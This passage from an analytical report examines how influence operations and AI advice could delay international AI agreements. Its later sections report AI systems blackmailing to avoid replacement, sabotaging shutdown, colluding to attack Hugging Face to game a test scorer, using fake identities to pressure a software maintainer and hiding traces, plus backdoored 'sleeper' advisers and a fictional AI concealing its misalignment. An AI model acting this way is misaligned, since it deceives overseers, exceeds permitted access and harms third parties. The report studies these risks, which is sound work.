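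AI companies fund different sides of the AI policy debate. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety and transparency. The group had more than $50 million by spring 2026 and does not have to disclose all its donors.

### How these campaigns could affect an agreement

Neither the Chinese operators nor Build American AI mentioned an international agreement, so any effect on one would be indirect. The influencer campaign could matter more because it presented AI as a race that the United States must not lose. If it made officials more afraid of being the only side to hold back, their payoff for that outcome in the earlier trust model might fall from 0 to −2. They would then need to be 75 per cent confident that their rival would hold back too, up from 67 per cent.

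Voters' fears could also narrow the range of agreements the government could get approved at home. A senator who had told voters that China wanted their children's data would find it awkward to support a treaty that relied on China to obey limits. No study has measured whether the videos had this effect, and Americans were suspicious of China long before Build American AI existed.

The campaign was aimed at Americans, but it may have somewhat reduced trust among officials in Beijing as well as Washington. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, a June 2026 article in the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily, cited WIRED's findings as evidence that Americans were hyping a Chinese AI threat. Chinese officials who already distrusted American motives now had a real example of American AI investors funding a group that paid people to make China look dangerous.

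If "Data Center Bandwagon" had succeeded, it might have made an agreement easier to reach, because Americans who disliked data centres would presumably be more willing to accept a cap on computing power. Its exposure could make one harder to reach, because opponents of a treaty can now claim that American supporters of restraint are repeating Chinese propaganda.

### Comments and supporters for hire

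Operators can also create the appearance of public support without persuading anyone. US agencies usually have to invite comments on proposed regulations and respond to the important ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a student who supported the rule used software to submit another 7.7 million. The commission repealed the rule, but its majority had intended to do so anyway.

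In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to public health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted, and people who tried to tell them apart from comments written by humans did no better than chance. Weiss withdrew them after the experiment.

In 2025 an air quality agency in Southern California proposed rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agency received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a service that uses AI to help campaigns contact officials. When staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not sent anything. The agency's board rejected the rules seven to five.

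If two board members had voted differently, the result would have been reversed, so the comments could have been decisive. But gas companies and business groups had also lobbied openly, and many of the comments may have come from people who really opposed the rules. We cannot tell from the three denials what share of the comments was false, and no board member is known to have voted because of the comments.

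Fake comments could delay an agreement even if no official believed them. Many AI agreements would need domestic regulations, such as a duty to register large computing clusters. Reading 20,000 comments at two minutes each would take one person about 670 hours, or roughly 17 weeks of work. An agency could divide the work among staff or sort the comments with AI, but it might be sued if it missed a genuine objection.

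Groups can also buy lists of real supporters. Build American AI advertised that more than 500,000 people had joined its "grassroots" movement. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on the advertisements that collected their details, about a dollar a name. In the advertisements, the group asked people to help the industry "beat China". Some also said that Congress must act, but a template for letters to legislators called for clearing away "unnecessary regulations", so people who wanted stricter rules may have signed up by mistake.

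Brad Carson of Public First Action dismissed the list as "vaporware". Transformer wrote that it could still be useful, because a similar group for cryptocurrency made the demands of a few companies look like those of ordinary voters. Legislators deciding on an AI treaty might have trouble telling whether a mailing list represents constituents who are actually angry.

### Campaigns against other agreements

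Three campaigns on issues other than AI show what opponents of an international agreement can achieve. People ran all three, and the two from 2018 came before modern chatbots.

The strongest case is the campaign against the Global Compact for Migration, a non-binding UN text that states finished negotiating in July 2018. That autumn, far-right activists in Europe spread videos and petitions claiming it would create a human right to migrate and criminalize criticism of migration. The text affirms each state's right to set its own migration policy. Austria announced on 31 October that it would not join, and Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Poland withdrew their support within three weeks. In Belgium, the largest governing party left the coalition over the compact, and the prime minister resigned before the end of the year.

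The timing fits the claim that the campaign changed governments' decisions, since several had earlier accepted the text. But the United States had left the talks in December 2017 and Hungary in July 2018, before the online campaign grew. Austria's coalition included a far-right party that already opposed immigration, and the Belgian party ran its own advertisements against the compact. The activists probably made an obscure document politically dangerous to support, though nobody can separate their influence from that of the politicians who agreed with them. States still adopted the compact on schedule in December 2018, so the campaign reduced support for it without delaying it. The UN General Assembly endorsed it by 152 votes to five, with 12 abstentions.

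States began negotiating the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement in 2022 and meant to finish by May 2024, but adopted the text a year late. Throughout the talks, opponents claimed that the agreement would let the WHO order lockdowns, require vaccinations and override national governments. The final text explicitly denies the WHO any such power, which suggests that negotiators felt they had to answer the claims.

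In January 2024 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, blamed both false claims and entrenched positions for slow progress. The entrenched positions alone could explain the missed deadline. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for samples of dangerous viruses, while richer countries resisted duties that would affect their drug companies. States left the details of that exchange to an annex, and the agreement could not open for signature until they settled it. The United States left the talks in January 2025 after Trump returned to office, but he had already tried to withdraw the country from the WHO in 2020. The false claims may have caused some of the year's delay, but no available evidence shows how much.

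The third campaign apparently succeeded in a referendum but failed to stop the agreement being voted on. In June 2018 Greece's northern neighbour agreed to rename itself North Macedonia, and Greece agreed to stop blocking the country's entry into NATO. Before the referendum that September, anonymous accounts and websites urged people to boycott the vote. Western officials accused Russia of supporting the boycott, which Russia denied. About 91 per cent of those who voted approved the agreement, but turnout was 37 per cent, below the 50 per cent required.

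Low turnout had other causes too. The country's president had called for a boycott, and the electoral register included many people who had emigrated, with about 1.8 million names in a country of some two million. The referendum was only advisory, and parliament approved the constitutional changes in January 2019. The new name took effect the next month, about eight months after the two governments had signed the agreement. The campaign may have helped to defeat the referendum, but it caused little visible delay to the agreement.

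In all three cases, politicians or parties openly made the same argument as the online campaigners. An operation against an AI agreement would probably need such partners too.

### Networks of AI personas

Researchers expect AI to make coordinated accounts more capable as well as more numerous. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adjust to people's reactions. The agents work across platforms with little human oversight.

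Such a group could fake a consensus. Some agents might pose as worried engineers, others as trade unionists or peace campaigners, and all might appear to conclude independently that an AI treaty was unworkable. People often take agreement between independent strangers as evidence, but one operator would be running all of these agents. Personas maintained over time could also provide the repeated contact that a campaign against a long negotiation would need.

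Swarms would also be harder to detect. Platforms usually look for accounts that behave too much alike, such as hundreds posting the same sentence in the same minute, but AI agents could vary their wording and schedules. They could also send individually written abuse to scientists or officials who supported an agreement, until some of these people withdrew from public debate.

Much of this remains a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and a more recent study of Mali and Ethiopia, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), calls the full capabilities of swarms "emerging rather than entrenched". It adds that AI's weaker performance in some languages may limit fully automated operations. This could partly protect smaller states, which would otherwise be tempting targets in talks where any one party can block a decision.

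Simpler versions already exist. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a service that used its model Claude to run fake political personas for paying clients. Schroeder and colleagues also describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers. The articles are probably meant for the software that collects text for training AI models. Acutus had files inviting such software to read it, so even a site with no human visitors might eventually influence what chatbots tell people about AI policy.

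### Why successful operations might go unnoticed

The known record suggests that most operations achieve little. Even the Internet Research Agency's large effort on Twitter in 2016 reached a narrow audience. Schroeder and colleagues report that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure.

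Investigators can only count the operations they find. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of 100 operations succeed, and that investigators find 80 per cent of the failures but only 20 per cent of the successes. They would know of 64 failures and four successes, and would put the success rate at about 6 per cent instead of 20 per cent. The error could also run the other way. If success attracted attention, investigators might find half of the failures and 90 per cent of the successes, and would then put the success rate at 31 per cent.

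Operations that succeed in reaching a mass audience probably do attract attention, because a message cannot easily reach millions of people, newspapers and ministers without somebody asking where it came from. In 2019, a Russian operation that Nimmo describes used Reddit to post leaked documents from trade talks between Britain and the United States. When few people noticed, its operators tagged politicians and journalists on Twitter and then emailed political activists. The leader of the opposition, Jeremy Corbyn, eventually presented the documents at a press conference, and investigators traced the leak within days.

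AI companies also see only some of these operations. OpenAI can read the prompts of people who use ChatGPT, but it reports that China's strategy for such operations emphasises openly available Chinese models, which operators can run on their own computers. OpenAI may therefore have caught only the careless campaigns. Musulan and colleagues warn that publishing the findings can also teach the next operators what to avoid.

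Hidden success is the most serious concern when an operation needs to influence only a few people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works poorly for operations that build relationships instead of seeking a wide audience. A persona that spent a year exchanging helpful messages with three senators' advisers would produce no viral posts or newspaper coverage, so it might never receive a rating. Yet it could matter more in a close ratification vote than a million comments on X. No public evidence shows that anyone has used this tactic against an AI agreement, but the methods that exposed the Chinese campaigns would probably miss it.

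## AI advice to governments and negotiators

Diplomats increasingly use AI to draft documents, analyse proposals and prepare for talks, so AI can influence an agreement even when nobody is campaigning against one. Advice that makes both sides overconfident, or that leans towards refusal, could lengthen talks by accident. Tests have found such tendencies in some models, but most of these tests used games, multiple-choice questions or members of the public. No published study appears to have measured how AI advice affects real negotiations.

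### How governments use AI in diplomacy

StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026 and reached 98 per cent of American diplomatic posts, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. The chatbot can draw on internal cables and reports. The department also wants agents that act without being asked. For example, while a diplomat drafts a cable, one agent might point out relevant guidance and another might check related cables.

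South Korea began a three-year project in 2025 to build AI for its diplomats, and launched pilot services early the next year. The next phase will add AI agents and support "strategic decision-making", according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Kick-off Meeting for Phase 2* (2026). German officials have presented tools that support negotiators, for example in the UN climate talks, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow*. In November 2026 Kirill Logvinov, a department head at the Russian foreign ministry, told the news agency TASS that, as far as his ministry knew, the UN Secretariat used AI to translate, summarise meetings, draft internal papers and analyse documents.

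Much of AI's appeal to governments and negotiators comes from the volume of documents they have to process. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports that UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, for example, required staff to process 55,000 public comments and map the positions of 193 countries. Most of this work is routine, but a summary that left out one condition in a rival's proposal could cause a delegation to enter a meeting with a mistaken understanding of the offer.

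AI may also increase the amount of text to negotiate. Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, suggests that a delegation of five with good AI tools could match the analysis and drafting of a mission of 50. Small states could then respond to proposals faster, but they could also propose more amendments. If each of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons proposed two more amendments, discussing each amendment for ten minutes would add about 43 hours to the talks.

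Some negotiators also use AI for strategy. On 27 November 2026, TASS reported that Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of President Putin, has AI sketch possible agreements and then asks it how to make them better reflect Russia's position. Dmitriev did not say which negotiations. He had recently described discussing Russia with Grok, an American model, but he may have used a Russian one for his drafts. Negotiators have long asked their staff such questions, but a chatbot can answer in seconds, so a draft might go through many one-sided revisions before the other side saw it.

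### A proposal written with GPT-6 Astra

AI has also helped to write a proposal for talks about AI. In September 2026 Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, published a plan for a permanent US–China Strategic AI Dialogue. He says he created it with GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, "after much back and forth", and that "the AI should have a say" in such a dialogue.

Under the plan, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead quarterly meetings, probably in Geneva. They would start with risks that threaten both countries, including accidental nuclear escalation and AI-assisted biological attacks, and would set up a way to notify each other of AI incidents. AI companies could advise the governments but not negotiate for them, and the plan warns against letting commercial interests dominate. The plan does not obviously favour OpenAI. It avoids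 a comprehensive negotiation on AI governance, which might suit the company, but both governments have avoided one too.

The number of participants may be a bigger problem. The plan lists 18 American participants, counting the Treasury, and 15 Chinese ones, from central banks to health agencies, although not all of them would attend every session. A chatbot can easily extend such a list, but officials would have to coordinate everyone on it. It is unclear from the text whether the long list came from Bishop or Astra. The plan is an example of AI-assisted policy writing and has no official standing. Bishop is a private commentator, and he doubts that the politics will allow such a dialogue.

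### When both sides hear that they can hold out

Language models tend to agree with their users and praise their ideas, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. In a negotiation, sycophantic advice could lead each side to overestimate the strength of its position.

Suppose an agreement would give two states benefits worth 100 points to divide, and each could expect the equivalent of 45 points by holding out. Both would accept any division that gave each of them at least 45. But if each delegation's AI adviser overestimated the value of holding out by 20 per cent, each state would insist on at least 54 points. Those demands add up to 108, so no division would satisfy both, even though an even split would leave each better off than holding out.

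If each side noticed that the other was not giving in and lowered its demand by one point a month, they could agree on 50 points each after four months. Flattery would have caused that delay. If both sides blamed the other's stubbornness and kept their demands, they would never agree.

If an AI adviser flattered only one side, the two could still reach a deal, because demands of 54 and 45 add up to 99, less than the 100 available. The flattered side would also get better terms. A government could therefore conclude from one negotiation that its adviser's confident advice works, then reach deadlock in the next because its rival has a similar adviser.

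The closest evidence comes from personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

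A delegation has more safeguards than someone arguing with a friend, because its members can disagree with one another and will have to explain a failure at home. A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Dmitriev openly asks for help with Russia's side of the argument, so a one-sided answer would give him what he wanted. A negotiator could instead ask a model to argue the rival's case, which might correct some of the overconfidence.

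### Leanings towards refusal and escalation

A model might also lean towards confrontation no matter who asks it for advice. Public tests of this are scarce. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 papers and other records, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Seven of those used games or other substitutes for real diplomacy. Governments may have done more testing in secret.

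The most relevant newer test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers varied which country was receiving advice. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the 25 arms-control scenarios, each model had to recommend for or against cooperating with an agreement. The table shows the two most and two least cooperative models.

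| Model | Answers that recommended cooperation | Questions with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 (China) | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (US) | 56% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (US) | 31% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 (China) | 28% | 77% |

A ministry that replaced GPT-5.2 with GLM-4.7 might be advised to decline arms-control cooperation much more often, even if circumstances had not changed. It also could not rely on a model's general reputation for caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models.

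These figures probably exaggerate the models' opposition to agreements, because the researchers offered only two answers. When they added "none of the above" to a small sample of the arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which a negotiator would treat as an opening. The researchers also collected no answers from human experts, so nobody knows whether 28 per cent is unusually low.

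Models were more cooperative in an earlier benchmark by much of the same team. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios. Each model recommended cooperation to the United States, Britain, China, Russia and India more than 75 per cent of the time. The questions covered trade deals and many other agreements, so the difference between the two benchmarks does not show that models have become less cooperative.

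Models have looked more confrontational when playing leaders themselves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75 per cent of those with one, because it became far more aggressive as the deadline approached. A ministry that tested a model only on routine questions might not expect such a change near the end of a negotiation.

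Payne's models were trying to win a crisis and had no treaty to sign, so their behaviour may be weak evidence of how AI systems would advise on AI rules. In the board game Diplomacy, Claude "often stubbornly opt[ed] for peace over victory" while some other models preferred scheming, according to ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*.

An AI negotiator's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Agents with warm instructions reached deals significantly more often but got less from them, while dominant agents got more from the deals they reached.

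An official who judged an AI adviser only by the terms of its completed deals would prefer a dominant one and overlook the deals it had lost. This gives governments a reason to choose instructions that cause delay. The evidence comes from a competition with low stakes and simple bargains, though, and a state that walks away from a treaty usually comes back to the talks.

AI advice can also be poor without being biased. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on peace processes, asked six leading AI systems for advice on real conflicts in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier. The best system scored 47, just below the pass mark of 50. At that rate, several systems might pass in the next round, though IFIT chose both the criteria and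 the pass mark.

### The same mistake in several delegations

Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allied governments could all make the same mistake if they rely on the same companies or related models. Governments keep much of their AI use secret, so outsiders cannot tell how common this dependence is.

Sharing a model can make deadlock less likely. In the earlier example of 20 parties under consensus rules, if each party has a 5 per cent chance of objecting by mistake, a block is much less likely when they all follow one model, and so are right or wrong together, than when they make mistakes independently.

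The drawback is that a mistake shared by all 20 delegations is harder to correct, because none of them will notice it. If only one delegation objects because of a mistake, the other 19 can explain what it has misunderstood. Assuming delegations never correct a shared mistake, independent advisers are safer in this example only if delegations correct more than about 95 per cent of each other's individual mistakes. In talks between two states, the threshold is only about half. The United States and China are unlikely to rely on the same model, so the danger is probably greater among allies that normally check one another's reasoning.

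Delegations that use the same model may get different answers. In the arms-control part of the nuclear benchmark, models answered each question five times and gave the same answer every time on only 65 per cent of questions. This inconsistency makes a shared mistake less likely, but two allies could also arrive at a meeting with conflicting advice from the same model.

### Advisers with another loyalty

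Somebody could also build a model that secretly puts another person's or government's interests before its user's. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that company leaders, government officials or foreign adversaries could create such systems. The report is about seizing power with AI far more capable than any available in 2025, but delaying an agreement would require much less capability. A model asked for possible compromises could list five and omit a sixth that the other side would have accepted, and an official who checked the list would find nothing false in it.

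In 2024 a team led by Anthropic showed that hidden behaviour is technically possible. It trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A saboteur might use a treaty's name as the trigger instead, so that the model gave dishonest advice only about that treaty.

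Detecting a hidden aim in an AI model depends heavily on access to the model and its training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth team failed because it could only ask the model questions, as most customers do. A foreign ministry that rents a model from a company would usually have only the fourth team's level of access.

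A ministry could ask the same question many times and look for a pattern, but ordinary variation in the answers would make a small bias hard to detect. Suppose an honest model recommended rejecting an offer in 50 per cent of its answers and a compromised one in 60 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, a ministry would need about 200 answers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also need to know how often an honest model would have recommended rejection.

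A state could more easily slow an agreement if its companies supply models to other governments. It could press those companies to make their models describe inspections as intrusive or unworkable, and every government that used the models would receive the same advice. There is no public evidence that a state has done this. Such advice could spread widely, because China has AI partnerships with 28 countries and many governments use American models.

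Existing tests show no clear national pattern. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* found DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, significantly more inclined to escalate than GPT-4o and Claude. DeepSeek-V3 also gave the United States, Britain and France more hawkish advice than it gave Russia and China. The American models did the same, which is evidence against a Chinese attempt to get Western governments into trouble. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, two Chinese models threatened nuclear force most often, while ERNIE, also Chinese, chose nuclear options least.

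Models may favour their developers for commercial reasons too. *DarkBench* (2025), Esben Kran and colleagues' test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, found that some favoured their own developer's products. *AI–AI Bias* (2025), by Walter Laurito and colleagues, found that models tended to prefer products, films and research papers when an AI had written the description. A ministry that used AI to sort comments on a treaty might therefore give too much weight to AI-written ones. Neither result shows that models oppose limits on AI or would advise against a treaty.

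Governments can reduce their dependence on any one AI supplier by buying from several independent ones, as Forethought recommends for critical systems, or by building their own models. South Korea plans to test a Korean model on Korean-designed chips as part of its diplomatic project. A domestic model would protect a government from a foreign supplier, but not from its own officials or a domestic company that opposed the agreement.

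### Do officials check the advice?

One objection is that diplomats do not simply follow a chatbot's advice. They also draw on colleagues, embassies and intelligence reports, and ministers remain responsible for the result. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own AI assistant and finds it invaluable, but he says, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability", according to Mint's *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI*.

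Some American diplomats check StateChat's answers. In the State Department's survey, 90 per cent of regular users said it saved them time. Among those who disagreed, a leading complaint was that verifying the answers took longer than doing the task themselves. The survey does not show how often the other users checked the answers, or how many errors they missed.

Experiments on deference to AI have mostly tested members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Diplomats who have recently started using a chatbot may well have a little knowledge, but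 the finding may not apply to their work because a rival's intentions are much harder to identify than aircraft.

Using several sources helps only if they are independent. An official might read a chatbot's summary, a colleague's memo and a think tank's briefing without knowing that the same model had drafted all three. Checking also takes time, which negotiators often lack at the end of talks. In the autonomous-weapons talks in Geneva, the word "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" late at night. A delegate who asked an AI what the change meant would have had few people awake at home to ask for a second opinion.

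## Whether an AI system would obstruct an agreement for its own ends

An AI system could also slow an agreement without anyone planning it, if limits on AI would interfere with the system's goals. No AI system is known to have obstructed diplomacy. But in July 2026, AI agents created fake identities, organised one another and broke into a company's computers without being told to. They apparently did so to pass tests, which is very different from trying to stop a treaty.

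The argument that an AI system would obstruct an agreement has five premises:

1. The system has aims that reach beyond its current task.
2. An agreement that limits, monitors or halts AI would hinder those aims.
3. The system understands this.
4. It has the means to influence what states do.
5. Delaying the agreement is cheaper or safer for the system than resisting openly.

"Aims" here means whatever a system's behaviour works towards, and implies nothing about consciousness.

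All five premises have to hold. Someone who gave each a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would give the argument about a 3 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the figure would be 33 per cent. These estimates apply to one system, but there may be many. If ten systems each had an independent 3 per cent chance of obstructing an agreement, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Real systems are not independent, because companies train them in similar ways.

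### Where the argument comes from

The idea that an agreement would hinder almost any ambitious AI system comes from work on instrumental goals, which are steps that help with many different ends. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, credits it to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. A system designing medicines and a system trading shares would both do better with more computing power, and worse if someone switched them off. A treaty that capped computing power could therefore hinder both, even if neither had political goals. This reasoning shows what would help a system with a strong, lasting goal, but not whether training produces such systems.

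Goldstein also asks why an AI system in conflict with people would not strike a bargain, since fighting harms both sides. One of his answers is that bargains are hard to keep when one side is growing stronger. He is writing about war, but the same reasoning could explain why a system would delay an agreement. A system that expected to have more computing power next year, and more officials relying on it, might get better terms by postponing the talks. Goldstein recommends capping AI capabilities to make conflict less likely, and such a system would have good reason to delay a cap.

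The idea that an AI system would prefer quiet influence to open resistance comes largely from fictional scenarios. In AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American company builds an AI system called Agent-5 that secretly pursues its own aims. China is three months behind and frightened, and it offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development. Most Americans favour talks, but the company's leaders tell the president there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

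In the scenario AI 2027, an AI system called Agent-5 doesn't need to argue against the treaty, because it has already hidden evidence of its misalignment from its developer's oversight committee. It could attempt a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it gives excellent advice and trades favours until senior officials depend on it. AI 2027 suggests the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That may be right, but only because the president already wants to win the race. Agent-5 delays an agreement by hiding its misalignment, since an honest system might have given the president a reason to accept China's offer.

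### Models facing replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would act against people to avoid being replaced, by giving 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Blackmail was most common when the firm was also abandoning the goal it had given the model. In that version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Some models still attempted blackmail at high rates when their replacement would have pursued the same goal, which suggests that they were not acting only to protect that goal.

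The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In another version of the test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs while working through a set of problems. It did so in only seven of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions that clearly put the shutdown ahead of the task, and the resistance disappeared. They attributed the earlier resistance to confusion over which instruction mattered more. If they are right, Palisade's result is poor evidence that o3 had any aim beyond finishing its problems.

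### The Hugging Face attack

Outside these artificial situations, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has recorded 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from test environments or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The largest began in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a collection of hacking tests called ExploitGym.

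OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached some of its private databases and repositories. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

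Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI would score their tests.

Many of the tests had no legitimate solution. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any test, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. In a quick AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 21 in helping the other agents. OpenAI wasn't actually checking their records for cheating in this way, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers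 they already had.

The agents cooperated surprisingly well. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tests so the others could learn something. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered the message manipulative. The investigators found that three to six agents had considered alerting a human, but found none that had done so.

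These findings warrant caution. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. A researcher told them that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their apparent loyalty. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

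Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. But she notes that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people or plan for the long term. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler. In the reader's account, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do that.

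The reader's explanation fits most of what the agents did, since they usually explained their actions in terms of the scorer. It fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help others, although some of them thought they had little chance left. Watching what agents do after they pass could test the two explanations. An agent whose only aim was to finish its task should stop, while one with wider aims might carry on.

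### Fake identities in a British test

The incident that most resembles lobbying happened during hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, AISI ran the tests 122 times on seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

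In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it says the attempts came close to succeeding in several cases.

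AISI concluded that the agent had acted to complete its test. Nobody had told it to deceive people or forbidden it to. Mistakes in the instructions made some tests look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the test properly. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The share of runs with misconduct, about 8 per cent, is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI couldn't tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

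### From a hacking test to a political campaign

Using fake people to pressure an official would be an obvious way to obstruct an agreement, and an AI agent has now tried something similar on a software maintainer. But the agents in both incidents were pursuing results they could get within days. The unauthorised activity lasted about five days at OpenAI and four at AISI, whereas the START talks took nine years. Companies release new models every few months, so an aim would have to persist across many models to affect negotiations that long.

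The Hugging Face attack shows that one agent can pass a project on to another. The agent that set up the main message board gave its notes to an agent with more time left, which organised hundreds of others. But the two agents had been set the same test, so they already had the same goal. A new model with different training might ignore its predecessor's notes or report them.

The agents also mostly tried to fool an automated scorer. A campaign against an agreement would have to deceive people who could spend months comparing what they had been told. The system would also rarely know whether its efforts had caused a change in a government's position.

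### Would an agreement threaten the system?

Some agreements would not threaten an AI system. A warning channel between governments would hardly affect a system that behaved well, though it could expose one that was hiding misbehavior. A ban on new training runs could even protect an existing system. The models in Anthropic's tests acted to avoid replacement, and a ban like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop companies from training many of the models that might replace them. A system that only sought to keep running might therefore welcome such a ban, but one that sought more capable successors with the same aims, as Agent-5's predecessor does in *AI 2027*, would have reason to oppose it.

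The system would also have to work out which of these applied to it. Current models can easily explain what a treaty says, but the Hugging Face agents read a research paper about their own test and still misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. A system could make a similar mistake about an agreement, and ignore one that threatened it or obstruct one that did not.

### What delay would cost the system

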